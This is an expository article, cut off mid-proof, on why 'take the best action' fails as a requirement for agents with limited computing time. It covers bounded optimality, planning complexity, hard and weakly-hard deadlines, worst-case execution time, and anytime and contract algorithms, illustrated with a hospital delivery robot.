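# Specifying acceptable behavior for agents that cannot compute optimal actions in time

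## Why "take the best action" cannot be the requirement

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a delivery robot. People who build agents need a requirement (or specification), which states what behavior is acceptable under given assumptions about the environment and the machine. They also need verification, a proof or statistical test that the agent meets the requirement. For many agents, the requirement cannot be "always take the best available action", because the surroundings change while the agent works out which action is best, and the answer comes too late to be of use. Economists and AI researchers have nonetheless long used a precise version of this requirement as their ideal of rational behavior.

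Suppose a delivery robot rolls down a hospital corridor at one meter per second while a nurse, six meters away, walks toward it at the same speed. They will meet in three seconds, but the robot's planner needs five seconds to compare every possible route and find the best one. If the robot keeps rolling while the planner runs, it hits the nurse two seconds before the planner finishes. If it stops, the nurse is one meter away when the planner finishes, and the route it finds is the best one for where she was five seconds earlier.

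Calling an action "best" requires a scale for comparing outcomes. A utility function provides one by assigning a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the best action in decision theory is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The standard mathematical model for choices of this kind is the Markov decision process. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013, originally from 1995) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p_{ij}^k$ that action $k$ in state $i$ leads to state $j$, and the cost $c_i^k$ of taking action $k$ in state $i$. (A cost is a utility with its sign reversed.) "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.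 A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. An optimal policy has the lowest expected total cost from every starting state.

This model does not represent thinking time. The state changes only when the agent acts, so the nurse in effect stops moving until the planner finishes.

### What the agent does and what its program can do

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* accounts for computation time by separating the agent function from the agent program. The agent function $f$ is an abstract mapping from every possible history of perceptions to an action. The agent program $l$ is the code that produces the behavior on a particular machine $M$, which executes only a finite number of instructions in each time step. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of the step, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action.

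Every program therefore induces some agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as $Agent(l, M)$. It records what the agent really does at each instant, dithering included. The feasible functions are the ones that some program can produce on the given machine:

$$Feasible(M) = \{ f \mid f = Agent(l, M) \text{ for some program } l \text{ that runs on } M \}$$

Feasibility is a much stricter requirement than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its output, but feasible only if some program on the agent's machine returns it at the right moment.

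Memory limits alone exclude almost all agent functions from the feasible set, however fast the machine is. Over 23 ticks, an agent that receives one of two percepts at each tick could meet $2^{24}-2$ percept histories. If it has two actions to choose from, there are $2^{2^{24}-2}$ ways of assigning actions to those histories. One megabyte of memory holds $2^{23}$ bits, which allows at most $2^{2^{23}}$ different programs.

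Let $V(f, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility of the history that function $f$ produces, averaged over the environments $\mathbf{E}$ that the designer expects. The optimal function $f_{opt}$ maximizes $V$ over all agent functions. That definition does not include the machine $M$, so there is no reason to expect $f_{opt}$ to be feasible. Russell and Subramanian argue that $f_{opt}$ is usually infeasible outside trivial environments.

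In tournament chess, a programmer can write a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game and then makes the best move. This program would play perfectly if there were no clock, but in a tournament it would run out of time and lose while still searching. It therefore doesn't carry out the optimal function for tournament chess.

### Three ideals that leave out computing time

Perfect rationality, one of the older definitions of rationality that Russell and Subramanian classify, requires an agent to maximize expected utility at every instant, given what it has perceived. In a 1960s passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician Leonard Savage shows how much this assumes with the example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even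 if the computation cost more than the prize. Perfect rationality may be harmless as an ideal, but it is useless as a requirement because every real robot in a busy corridor fails it, whether careful or dangerous.

Calculative rationality has the opposite defect, because an agent can satisfy it however late its answer comes. An agent is calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began to deliberate. Many systems meet this standard, and for a long time AI researchers built such systems first and sped them up afterwards. But a calculatively rational chess program may take $10^{50}$ times too long over a move, and the hospital robot with its five-second planner meets the standard even though it runs into the nurse while planning. Russell and Subramanian also suspect that such designs are poor starting points for fast agents, though they admit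 they have no proof.

A natural repair is to count thinking as one of the things the agent chooses. The statistician I. J. Good proposed maximizing expected utility with the costs of deliberation taken into account. Russell and Subramanian interpret this as metalevel rationality, which means that the agent carries out the best combination of computation and action for each decision, though they allow that there may be other readings. This requirement fails too. Say the robot has 1,000 candidate routes and time to simulate 30 of them. The best deliberation would include the best route among those 30, but to pick them, the robot would need to know roughly how all 1,000 simulations come out. The simulations now fit within the time limit, but choosing which ones to run requires a calculation that does not. Rough versions, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, work well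 in practice, but the requirement such a program meets is not metalevel rationality.

All three ideals set the standard for actions or deliberations regardless of which programs could produce them. To fix this, Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality, which optimizes over programs instead.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Perhaps the trouble is only that planning algorithms are still too slow. For decision problems whose states someone can list one by one, there is something to this. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling describe how to turn such a problem into a linear program, that is, the task of maximizing a sum subject to linear inequalities. Let $v_i$ be a variable for each state $i$, and let the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrink later costs. The program maximizes $\sum_i v_i$ subject to

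$$v_i \le c_i^k + \gamma \sum_j p_{ij}^k v_j \quad \text{for every state } i \text{ and action } k.$$

Each inequality limits $v_i$, the cost from state $i$, to at most the cost the agent would incur by taking action $k$ first and then continuing from the resulting state. The largest values of $v_i$ that satisfy all the inequalities are the optimal costs, and the best action in each state is one whose inequality holds with equality.

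Algorithms from around 1980 solve linear programs in polynomial time, so their running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. They are only weakly polynomial, because the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose operation count does not depend on the number of digits. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling had already pointed out that such an algorithm would give one for Markov decision problems. For a fixed discount factor, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) credit that result to earlier work by Yinyu Ye. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, lists a companion result, a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum games with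 chance moves in which both players see everything.

The problem is the number of states. Divide the hospital floor into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and put the robot and five people on it. If each can be in any cell, there are $400^6$ states, about $4 \times 10^{15}$, and the linear program has a variable for each one. Computing the policy overnight and having the robot look up actions doesn't help much, because a table with one byte per state would fill about four petabytes. Lookup works very well for tic-tac-toe, where the optimal function is feasible.

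Yet the problem can be described briefly, with six positions and some rules about how people walk. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk distinguish two kinds of description in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*: flat ones, which list the states, and propositional ones, which describe a state by a set of true-or-false facts. Thirty such facts give about a billion states. Most planning problems that people care about come in the compact, propositional form, for which the complexity results are bad.

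Planning is hard even without uncertainty. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied STRIPS, a classic notation in which each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, recall that this holds even when each operator has only two preconditions and two postconditions.

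When outcomes depend on chance, the question becomes whether some plan reaches the goal with a given probability. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report that if the agent always sees the true state, this question is EXP-complete (also called EXPTIME-complete), meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. It drops to PSPACE-complete if the plan may take only polynomially many actions. Sometimes the only plans that work are exponentially large, so an agent could know that a plan exists and still not have time to write it down.

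Requiring only a nearly optimal policy does not reliably avoid the difficulty either, at least when the agent sees only part of the state, as a robot approaching a blind corner does. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that for several versions of this problem, polynomial-time algorithms either cannot or probably cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the optimum.

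The "probably" is needed because some of these results depend on an unproven assumption. Mathematicians proved in the 1960s that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the EXP-complete planning problem has none. For the PSPACE-complete problems, the same conclusion depends on P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) being different from PSPACE, which nobody has proved. That difference would follow from P ≠ NP, where NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, but P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

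Such assumptions can fail. Many hardness results assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must be. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The results that depended on the hypothesis may still be true, but it can no longer be used to support them.

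Hardness results have limited bearing on the robot because they concern the worst cases of problems that grow without limit, and the robot has one corridor of fixed size. Fortnow remarks that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that do fine on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could come with an algorithm too slow to use. Feasibility depends on how many seconds the computation takes on a given machine. A planner whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the map is still too slow if it takes five seconds and the nurse arrives in three. "Take the best action" would therefore still be the wrong requirement even if someone proved that P = NP. Complexity theory does explain why faster computers and better algorithms are unlikely to eliminate the problem in general.

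### What a usable requirement has to state

Programmers usually treat the answer and the time taken as separate matters. A sorting routine is correct if it returns the same items in order, and a routine that takes an hour over it is correct but slow. Someone else can measure the speed later. For the robot this division breaks down, because "turn left" is the right output after half a second and the wrong one after three. Its requirement has to cover what the agent does and when, together. (Among recent writers, Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, draws a related line between functional and behavioral correctness.)

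Anyone writing such a requirement must first decide what to judge. It could be a single act, as in a rule that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. It could be the program's average performance over all the corridors it may meet, but then a program can pass and still do badly in one of them. Or it could be a long run of decisions, in which early mistakes have little effect on the overall result, which is acceptable for choosing delivery routes but not for collisions.

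The requirement also needs a standard to judge the agent against. This could be the true optimum, the most that this machine could achieve, a fixed level that counts as good enough, or the score of some simpler controller. The choice determines whether any program can pass and whether passing means much.

A specification also needs to state its assumptions, which for agents include the hardware. A guarantee that the robot always stops in time may hold only if nobody walks faster than two meters per second, the sensors reach eight meters, and the processor is the one the engineers tested. A slower processor changes the agent function even when the code is identical.

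Finally, the robot's makers need evidence that it meets the requirement. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow and no others. A test covers less. If the robot completes 1,000 independent, typical trips without a collision, its makers can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which may or may not be low enough for a hospital. "Take the best action" is also hard to check, because an examiner must first work out what the best action was. The examiner has hours rather than three seconds, but faces the same $4 \times 10^{15}$ states. Even scoring a plan that someone else has supplied can be hard. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that, for compactly described problems, computing how likely a fixed sequence of actions is to succeed is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP.

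## How deadlines enter a requirement

Requirements usually express time as a deadline. Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline mainly as a fact about utility, although it looks like a fact about the surroundings (the nurse arrives in three seconds). They compare it with a starter's pistol, which also marks a moment on the clock. A sprinter gains nothing by leaving before the shot, whereas with a deadline it is acting afterward that gains nothing, as when a robot turns after the collision.

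They define three ways in which utility can depend on time. With a fixed deadline at time $t_d$, an action earns the same utility whenever the agent takes it before $t_d$, and makes no difference afterwards. With a fixed time cost, every unit of delay costs the same amount $c$, so that taking an action at $t_2$ instead of $t_1$ gives

$$U(t_2) = U(t_1) - c\,(t_2 - t_1).$$

Keeping a taxi waiting lowers utility at a roughly constant rate. The rate can't stay constant forever, because utilities have a finite range.

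With a stochastic deadline, the agent knows only how likely the deadline is to fall at each moment, and an action's utility is averaged over those possibilities. An agent that gets a warning, or "herald", can keep improving its answer until the warning comes and then act on the best one so far. Without a herald, more thinking may improve the answer or delay it past the deadline. If an answer of quality $q$ is ready at time $t$ and late answers are worth nothing, its expected value is $q\,(1 - P_d(t))$, where $P_d(t)$ is the probability that the deadline has already passed. Suppose the nurse may step into the robot's path at any moment between two and four seconds from now, all equally likely. A route of quality 0.7 that is ready after 2 seconds is worth 0.7. A route of quality 0.8 that takes 2.5 seconds is worth only $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. Russell and Subramanian describe this case but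 leave it out of their analysis.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers of real-time systems, computers whose results have to arrive on time, classify deadlines by what a late result is worth. TU Dresden's *Real-Time Scheduling* (2025) defines a soft deadline as one after which the result still has some use, and a firm deadline as one after which it has none. The system must never miss a hard deadline, usually because lateness does damage. Russell and Subramanian's fixed deadline is therefore a firm one.

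Hard, firm and soft deadlines are all special cases of a time/utility function, which gives the utility of finishing a task as a function of when it finishes. For a deadline at time $d$, the function is flat up to $d$. After that it slopes down if the deadline is soft and drops to zero if the deadline is firm. For a hard deadline, some writers let it drop to minus infinity. *A Time-Driven Scheduling Model for Real-Time Operating Systems* (Jensen, Locke and Tokuda, 1985) introduced these functions to the public literature as "time/value functions". According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, Jensen had designed a scheduler around them for a radar in the 1970s, but the radar never used it.

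If missing a hard deadline has a utility of minus infinity, then a design that misses it once in a billion runs and one that misses it every other run both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility can't be used to compare them. It seems better to keep a hard deadline out of the utility function and state it as a separate constraint, with a separate argument that the system meets it.

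Jensen has a different complaint, that deadlines don't show how much each task matters. A robot that misses one braking deadline and meets nine deadlines for refreshing its screen has a miss rate of 10%. So does a robot that brakes on time and misses one of the nine screen refreshes. A time/utility function can distinguish the two cases, but someone has to specify a curve for each task, on a common scale, whereas a deadline needs only one number. Li, Ravindran and Jensen use these functions anyway in *Utility Accrual Real-Time Scheduling with Probabilistically Assured Timeliness Performance*, which gives scheduling algorithms with probabilistic guarantees about timeliness.

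### Requirements that allow some misses

A system may never miss a hard deadline. Pazzaglia, Pannocchi and Biondi (2018) argue in *Beyond the Weakly Hard Model* that treating every deadline as hard can lead engineers to provide more computing power than the system needs, and leaves no way to represent a late response as a loss of performance. Calling a deadline soft or firm allows the system to miss it, but doesn't specify how often.

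Limiting the average miss rate is a poor compromise because it allows the misses to be consecutive. A controller that runs every 10 milliseconds runs 360,000 times an hour. If 99% of those runs must finish on time, the controller may miss 3,600 deadlines an hour. Missing them all in a row would leave the machine without control for 36 seconds.

Hamdaoui and Ramanathan's (m,k)-firm deadlines rule this out. In every $k$ consecutive jobs (a job is one run of a repeating task), at least $m$ must finish on time. Bernat, Burns and Llamosi (2001), in *Weakly hard real-time systems*, generalized the idea. They observed that most systems with "hard" deadlines could in fact miss some, provided the misses follow a known pattern, and they defined four such patterns:

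- at least $n$ of any $m$ consecutive jobs are on time;
- any $m$ consecutive jobs include $n$ in a row that are on time;
- at most $n$ of any $m$ consecutive jobs are late;
- no more than $n$ jobs in a row are late.

A task that alternates between on time and late completes at least two of any five consecutive jobs on time, but never two in a row, so it would not suit a program that has to compare two successive fresh readings. The notation is easy to misread because the "(m,k)" model counts jobs that are on time, while the "m-K" model, which is now more common, counts late ones.

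### What controllers can tolerate

The acceptable number of missed deadlines depends on the machine being controlled. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) works this out for feedback controllers, which read sensors at regular intervals and compute a correction. The criterion is stability, meaning that disturbances die out instead of growing.

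Suppose a two-wheeled robot's tilt halves each time its controller runs on time and grows by half each time the controller is late. One late run followed by one on-time run multiplies the tilt by $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so the robot recovers. Two late runs followed by one on-time run multiply it by 1.125, so a robot that keeps repeating this pattern falls over.

Real machines have several state variables, so matrices $A_H$ (for a hit) and $A_M$ (for a miss) take the place of 0.5 and 1.5. In the simplest case, if the controller never misses more than $n$ deadlines in a row, every possible history is a chain of blocks from the set

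$$\Sigma = \{A_H,\; A_H A_M,\; A_H A_M^2,\; \dots,\; A_H A_M^n\},$$

where each block is some number of misses and then a hit. (The rightmost matrix acts first.) Checking the blocks one at a time isn't enough, because two matrices that each shrink an error can make it grow when they alternate. The joint spectral radius $\rho(\Sigma)$ measures the fastest average growth per block over all infinitely long chains, and the system is stable exactly when $\rho(\Sigma) < 1$. No algorithm can decide this in every case, but software can calculate upper and lower bounds that are usually close together. An upper bound below 1 proves stability. A lower bound above 1 proves that some permitted sequence of misses makes the system unstable.

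The matrices also depend on what happens when a job misses its deadline. The motor command can drop to zero or hold its previous value. The operating system can kill the late job, let it finish and skip the next one, or let it finish while the next one waits in a queue. Maggio and colleagues tried all six combinations on an unstable test system and on a motor for electric car steering. The table gives the number of consecutive misses for which they proved stability.

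| Command and late job | Unstable test system | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, kill | 1 | any number |
| Zero, skip next | 1 | 17 |
| Zero, queue | 1 | 1 |
| Hold, kill | 5 | 2 |
| Hold, skip next | 2 | 1 |
| Hold, queue | 0 | 0 |

With killing or skipping, holding the command is better for the test system and worse for the motor. A requirement such as "at most two misses in a row" therefore means little unless it states what the system does when a job misses its deadline. Killing looks good in the table, but it can leave the controller's internal data half updated, and Maggio and colleagues consider the cleanup risky. The next job also starts from similar inputs, so it may well run late too.

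The "any number" entry shows how weak a requirement stability is. The motor settles down without any control, so it is stable even if every job misses its deadline and nobody can steer. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021) applied a broader analysis to 133 benchmark systems and concluded that a stability test alone doesn't give enough information about robustness to misses. (A separate paper, *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021), extends the stability analysis beyond consecutive misses.)

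*A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Seidel and colleagues balanced a real pendulum with a controller that ran every 5 milliseconds and made it miss up to three deadlines in any five jobs, with 100 runs of about two minutes for each condition. When the system killed late jobs and held the old command, their method could prove one older controller stable in the linear model of the pendulum, though with a very poor bound on how much it might amplify disturbances. With the maximum number of misses allowed, that controller kept the real pendulum upright only 82% of the time. Controllers that Seidel and colleagues had designed for this pattern of misses kept it upright essentially all the time.

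Their results also give a reason to prefer proofs to tests here. A standard optimal controller that took no account of misses kept the pendulum upright 52% of the time when misses came as often as the rule allowed, but only 23% when each permitted miss had a 50% chance of occurring. Testing at the highest miss rate would not have found the worst case. But in one of the milder conditions, where late jobs finished and the command dropped to zero, the special controllers made the pendulum swing more than the older ones did.

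### Checking that the tasks fit

To use any of these requirements, engineers have to know when jobs will finish. If several tasks share one processor, response-time analysis gives an upper bound. Let task $i$ need at most $C_i$ of processor time and start a new job every $T_i$. Tasks have fixed priorities, and a more important task interrupts a less important one at once. The worst case is the one where all tasks start together. The response time $R_i$, from the start of the job to its end, is then the first value at which this recurrence stops changing:

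$$R_i^{(n+1)} = C_i + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i^{(n)}}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j.$$

Here $hp(i)$ is the set of tasks with higher priority than task $i$, and the rounded-up fraction is the number of task $j$'s jobs that can delay task $i$. *Real Time Systems Design And Analysis* explains that the rounding makes the equation hard to solve directly, so one guesses a value and recalculates until it stops changing.

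Suppose the hospital robot has a control task that needs 2 milliseconds every 10, a perception task that needs 10 every 50, and a planner with the lowest priority that needs 12 every 50. Each job must finish before the next one of its kind starts. Control finishes in 2 milliseconds, since nothing interrupts it, and the recurrence gives 14 for perception. For the planner, starting from 12:

$$
\begin{aligned}
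R^{(1)} &= 12 + \lceil 12/10 \rceil \cdot 2 + \lceil 12/50 \rceil \cdot 10 = 12 + 4 + 10 = 26\\
R^{(2)} &= 12 + \lceil 26/10 \rceil \cdot 2 + \lceil 26/50 \rceil \cdot 10 = 12 + 6 + 10 = 28\\
R^{(3)} &= 12 + \lceil 28/10 \rceil \cdot 2 + \lceil 28/50 \rceil \cdot 10 = 12 + 6 + 10 = 28
\end{aligned}
$$

The planner finishes by 28 milliseconds, before its deadline of 50. Writing out the schedule confirms this. Control and perception use the processor until 14 milliseconds, the planner runs from 14 to 20, control interrupts for 2 milliseconds, and the planner runs again from 22 to 28.

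Small tasks that run often can delay other tasks more than their short run times suggest. If control needed 3 milliseconds instead of 2, the planner would finish at 34 milliseconds, six later than before, because control would interrupt it one more time. The calculation leaves out the time to switch between tasks and any waiting for shared data, which a real analysis has to include.

### How long the code can run

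Each $C_i$ is a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a piece of code can run on given hardware. No method can find one for every program, since that would mean deciding whether the program ever stops. Programmers of real-time systems therefore put a fixed limit on every loop.

One way to get a bound is to analyze the code without running it. A tool divides the program into blocks and uses a model of the processor to find the longest time $c_b$ that each block $b$ can take. It then finds the slowest path by maximizing $\sum_b c_b x_b$, where $x_b$ is the number of times block $b$ runs, subject to the loop limits and the structure of the program. The bound is safe if the model of the processor is right. Another way is to run the code many times on the real machine, take the longest time, and add a margin. This is much easier, but the true worst case may be longer than any measured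 time, and the margin is a guess.

Modern processors make both methods worse. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If reading from the cache takes 4 clock cycles and reading from main memory takes 200, then 1,000 reads can take 4,000 cycles or 200,000, and a tool that can't show that the data will be in the cache has to allow for the larger figure. On some processors, assuming that every read is slow can still underestimate the worst case, because a slow read can reorder later instructions and make the whole program faster. When several processor cores share a cache and a path to memory, a program's running time also depends on what the other cores are doing. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) is one of the continuing attempts to tighten estimates of this effect.

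Running times are even harder to bound on graphics processors (GPUs), which run the neural networks in many robots' perception systems. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPU programs consist of many small pieces that wait for each other's data and compete for the same hardware, which can delay a task unpredictably. Its scheduling method reduces the worst-case time by up to 32.8% compared with existing methods. The manufacturers' driver software is also often closed-source. *GCAPS* (2024) contains what its authors believe is the first formal analysis of worst-case response times under the default time-sharing of Nvidia's driver, published long after these chips were first used in vehicles. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes many missed deadlines in self-driving systems to closed-source drivers. On a self-driving bus,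 its scheduler cut the share of missed deadlines by 61% relative to the best earlier scheduler, but this result does not establish an upper bound on response time.

Engineers in industry often design for average running times plus a margin instead of attempting a formal bound, and accept that a burst of interrupts may cause some missed deadlines. Maggio and colleagues, some of whom work at Bosch, report that many products aim for a processor load above 80% to save money, a load that worst-case methods usually can't support.

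A probabilistic bound is a compromise that replaces the single maximum with a time that a run exceeds with at most some small probability, such as $10^{-9}$. One common method fits a curve to the longest measured times, using the same statistics that hydrologists use for rare floods, and extends it beyond the longest time observed. For a control task that runs 100 times a second, a probability of $10^{-9}$ per run means about one overrun in 2,800 hours of operation. Confirming that figure directly with 95% confidence would take three billion runs, or 347 days, without an overrun.

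The main objection is that the curve describes only the conditions of the test. If a rare branch of the code never ran during measurement, the curve does not include its running time. The robot may also meet more crowded corridors than it did in the test, or the manufacturer may update the driver.

Another objection is that the long-run miss rate doesn't determine how often misses occur in a row. If 1% of jobs are late and misses are independent, the chance that three given consecutive jobs are all late is one in a million. But overloads last for a while. If a late job is followed by another late one 90% of the time, the chance is $0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 0.81%, 8,100 times higher. For a controller that tolerates at most two misses in a row, the long-run miss rate is close to useless without some account of how misses cluster.

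### Mandatory and optional work

When running times are this uncertain, it helps to have work that the system can drop. The imprecise computation model therefore divides each task into a mandatory part, which must finish by the deadline, and an optional part, which improves the answer and may stop unfinished. When there isn't time for the exact result, the user gets an approximate one of acceptable quality (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 1991, *Algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations*). The model applies most naturally to what Liu, Lin and Natarajan, in *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results*, call monotone processes, whose intermediate results never become less accurate with more running time.

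Say the robot's planner needs its 12 milliseconds to find a route that avoids everyone, and any further time goes to making the route shorter. By its deadline at 50, control has run five times and perception once, so the time left for optional work is

$$50 - 12 - 5 \cdot 2 - 10 = 18 \text{ milliseconds.}$$

The recurrence gives the same result. A planner that needs $12 + 18 = 30$ milliseconds finishes at exactly 50 milliseconds. If it needed 31 milliseconds, it would still be running at 50, when control and perception both start again, and would finish at 65.

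This spare time also protects the mandatory part against bad estimates. If perception took 28 milliseconds instead of 10, the planner would have no time for improvements but would still have its safe route at 50 milliseconds. The requirement can therefore tolerate an error of a factor of 2.8 in the perception estimate, which is the one most likely to depend on a graphics processor. If the designers had made all 30 milliseconds mandatory, one extra millisecond of perception would break the requirement.

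The model must include a measure of how much the system loses by stopping early. *Approximation algorithms for imprecise computation tasks with 0/1 constraint* describes a version in which the error is the amount of optional work left undone, so every millisecond counts the same. This assumption simplifies scheduling but is often false. A planner may make most of its improvement in the first 3 of its 18 milliseconds, in which case a scheduler that treats all 18 alike will give time to the wrong tasks. Under the 0/1 constraint in the title, an optional part must run completely or not at all, which suits work whose half-finished result is useless.

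The mandatory part is still hard to design. It must always finish within 12 milliseconds with an acceptable route, but in a crowded corridor there may be no such route. The designer then has to make the mandatory part something simpler, such as a command to brake.

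## Algorithms that can be stopped early and what they guarantee

A planner that keeps improving its route until time runs out is an anytime algorithm, a term Dean and Boddy introduced in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). It returns an answer whenever it stops, and usually a better one if it has run longer. Their example is a robot that has to classify each object on a conveyor belt after it emerges from behind a partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyzes its image of an object, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But objects arrive at irregular intervals and the belt may speed up, so a classifier that always takes two seconds would be too slow for some objects and leave time unused on others.

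A requirement for an anytime algorithm has to specify the acceptable answer quality for every running time, whereas a requirement with a fixed deadline can specify one time and one acceptable answer.

### Performance profiles

An algorithm's performance profile gives the quality of its answer as a function of running time. The profile of an ordinary algorithm is a single step, zero until the algorithm finishes and constant afterwards. Dean and Boddy were more interested in profiles with diminishing returns, where each extra millisecond adds no more quality than the one before. If several objects are on the belt and all the profiles have this shape, the robot can schedule its computation well by giving each small slice of time to the object where it adds the most quality.

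An algorithm does better on some inputs than on others, so a requirement has to specify which profile it means. Let $Q(x,t)$ be the quality of the answer to input $x$ after time $t$. The average and worst-case profiles are

$$Q_{avg}(t) = \mathbb{E}_x[Q(x,t)], \qquad Q_{worst}(t) = \min_x Q(x,t).$$

The hospital robot's planner might reach a quality of 0.9 after 12 milliseconds in quiet corridors and 0.5 in crowded ones. If three quarters of corridors are quiet, the average quality is 0.8 and the worst case is 0.5. A conditional profile keeps a separate curve of quality against running time for each kind of input. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) uses one curve for each level of input quality, since a planner can't find a good route from a bad map. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein,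 2001) uses a probabilistic profile, which gives the chance of each quality level after each running time.

A requirement based on a profile relies on several properties of the algorithm:

- someone can measure the quality of an answer;
- quality never falls as the algorithm runs;
- stopping the algorithm, or pausing and resuming it, takes almost no time;
- there is a known time by which the algorithm has its first answer.

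Measuring quality is often the hardest of these. Zilberstein lists three measures: how certain the answer is to be correct, how close it is to the exact answer, and how detailed it is. For routes, the natural measure is the route's length divided by that of the shortest route, but the robot doesn't know the shortest route. In Hansen and Zilberstein's example of a salesman touring several cities, the shortest tour may have length 100 in one problem and 250 in another, so a tour of length 250 could be optimal or two and a half times as long as necessary.

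An algorithm that can compare its answers can keep the best one found so far, so the quality never falls. This guarantee holds only while the problem stays the same. If the nurse changes direction, a route that was good 20 milliseconds ago may lead straight into her.

### Turning a contract algorithm into an interruptible one

Some anytime algorithms, called contract algorithms, must be given their running time before they start. For example, a robot's planner might lay a grid over the floor and search all of it, using a fine grid if it is given 30 milliseconds and a coarse one if it is given 5. If it is given 30 milliseconds but the robot stops it after 20, it may have nothing to return. An interruptible algorithm returns its current answer whenever the robot stops it. Interruptible algorithms suit a robot that can't predict when it will have to act, but contract algorithms are usually easier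 to build.

In 1991, Russell and Zilberstein suggested a simple way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The method runs the algorithm with a contract of 1 time unit, then restarts it with contracts of 2, 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the longest contract that has finished. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) analyzes how much time this wastes.

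Contract number $k$ has length $2^{k-1}$ and finishes at time $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{k-1} = 2^k - 1$. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract finishes, when the algorithm has spent the time but doesn't have the answer. If contract $k+1$ is about to finish, the best available answer comes from contract $k$. The elapsed time divided by the length of that contract is

$$\frac{2^{k+1}-1}{2^{k-1}} = 4 - \frac{1}{2^{k-1}} < 4.$$

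So at any time $t$ after the first contract ends, the robot has an answer at least as good as the one the algorithm would have given with a contract of $t/4$. If the first contract lasts one millisecond, a robot interrupted just before 31 milliseconds has the answer from the 8-millisecond contract. The robot has spent almost 16 milliseconds on the unfinished contract and 7 on shorter ones whose answers are obsolete.

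Bernstein and colleagues call the worst such ratio the acceleration ratio, because a processor four times as fast would make up for the loss. It limits the loss of speed, not quality. If the planner needs a contract of at least 12 milliseconds to find any route, the doubling schedule cannot return a route until its 16-millisecond contract finishes at 31 milliseconds. Starting with a 12-millisecond contract would produce one sooner.

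The conversion also wastes time when the robot knows its deadline. The hospital planner gets 30 milliseconds of processor time before its deadline at 50, and it could use all 30 on one contract. If it instead started with a 12-millisecond contract and then doubled to 24, the second contract would still be running when the 30 milliseconds ran out, and the robot would have to use the route from the first.

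### Why no schedule beats a factor of four

Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no sequence of contracts has a ratio below four on a single processor, whether the contracts triple in length or grow more gently. Bernstein and colleagues later proved a more general result, and for one processor their argument is short.

Let the contracts have increasing lengths $y_1, y_2, \dots$ (one that is no longer than an earlier one adds nothing), let $H_k = y_1 + \dots + y_k$ be the time when contract $k$ finishes, and let $r$ be the acceleration ratio. Just before contract $k+1$ finishes, the best answer comes from contract $k$, so

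$$H_{k+1} \le r\,y_k = r\,(H_k - H_{k-1}).$$

Write $P_k = H_{k+1}/H_k$ for the factor by which the elapsed time grows. Dividing by $H_k$ gives

$$P_k \le r\left(1 - \frac{1}{P_{k-1}}\right).$$

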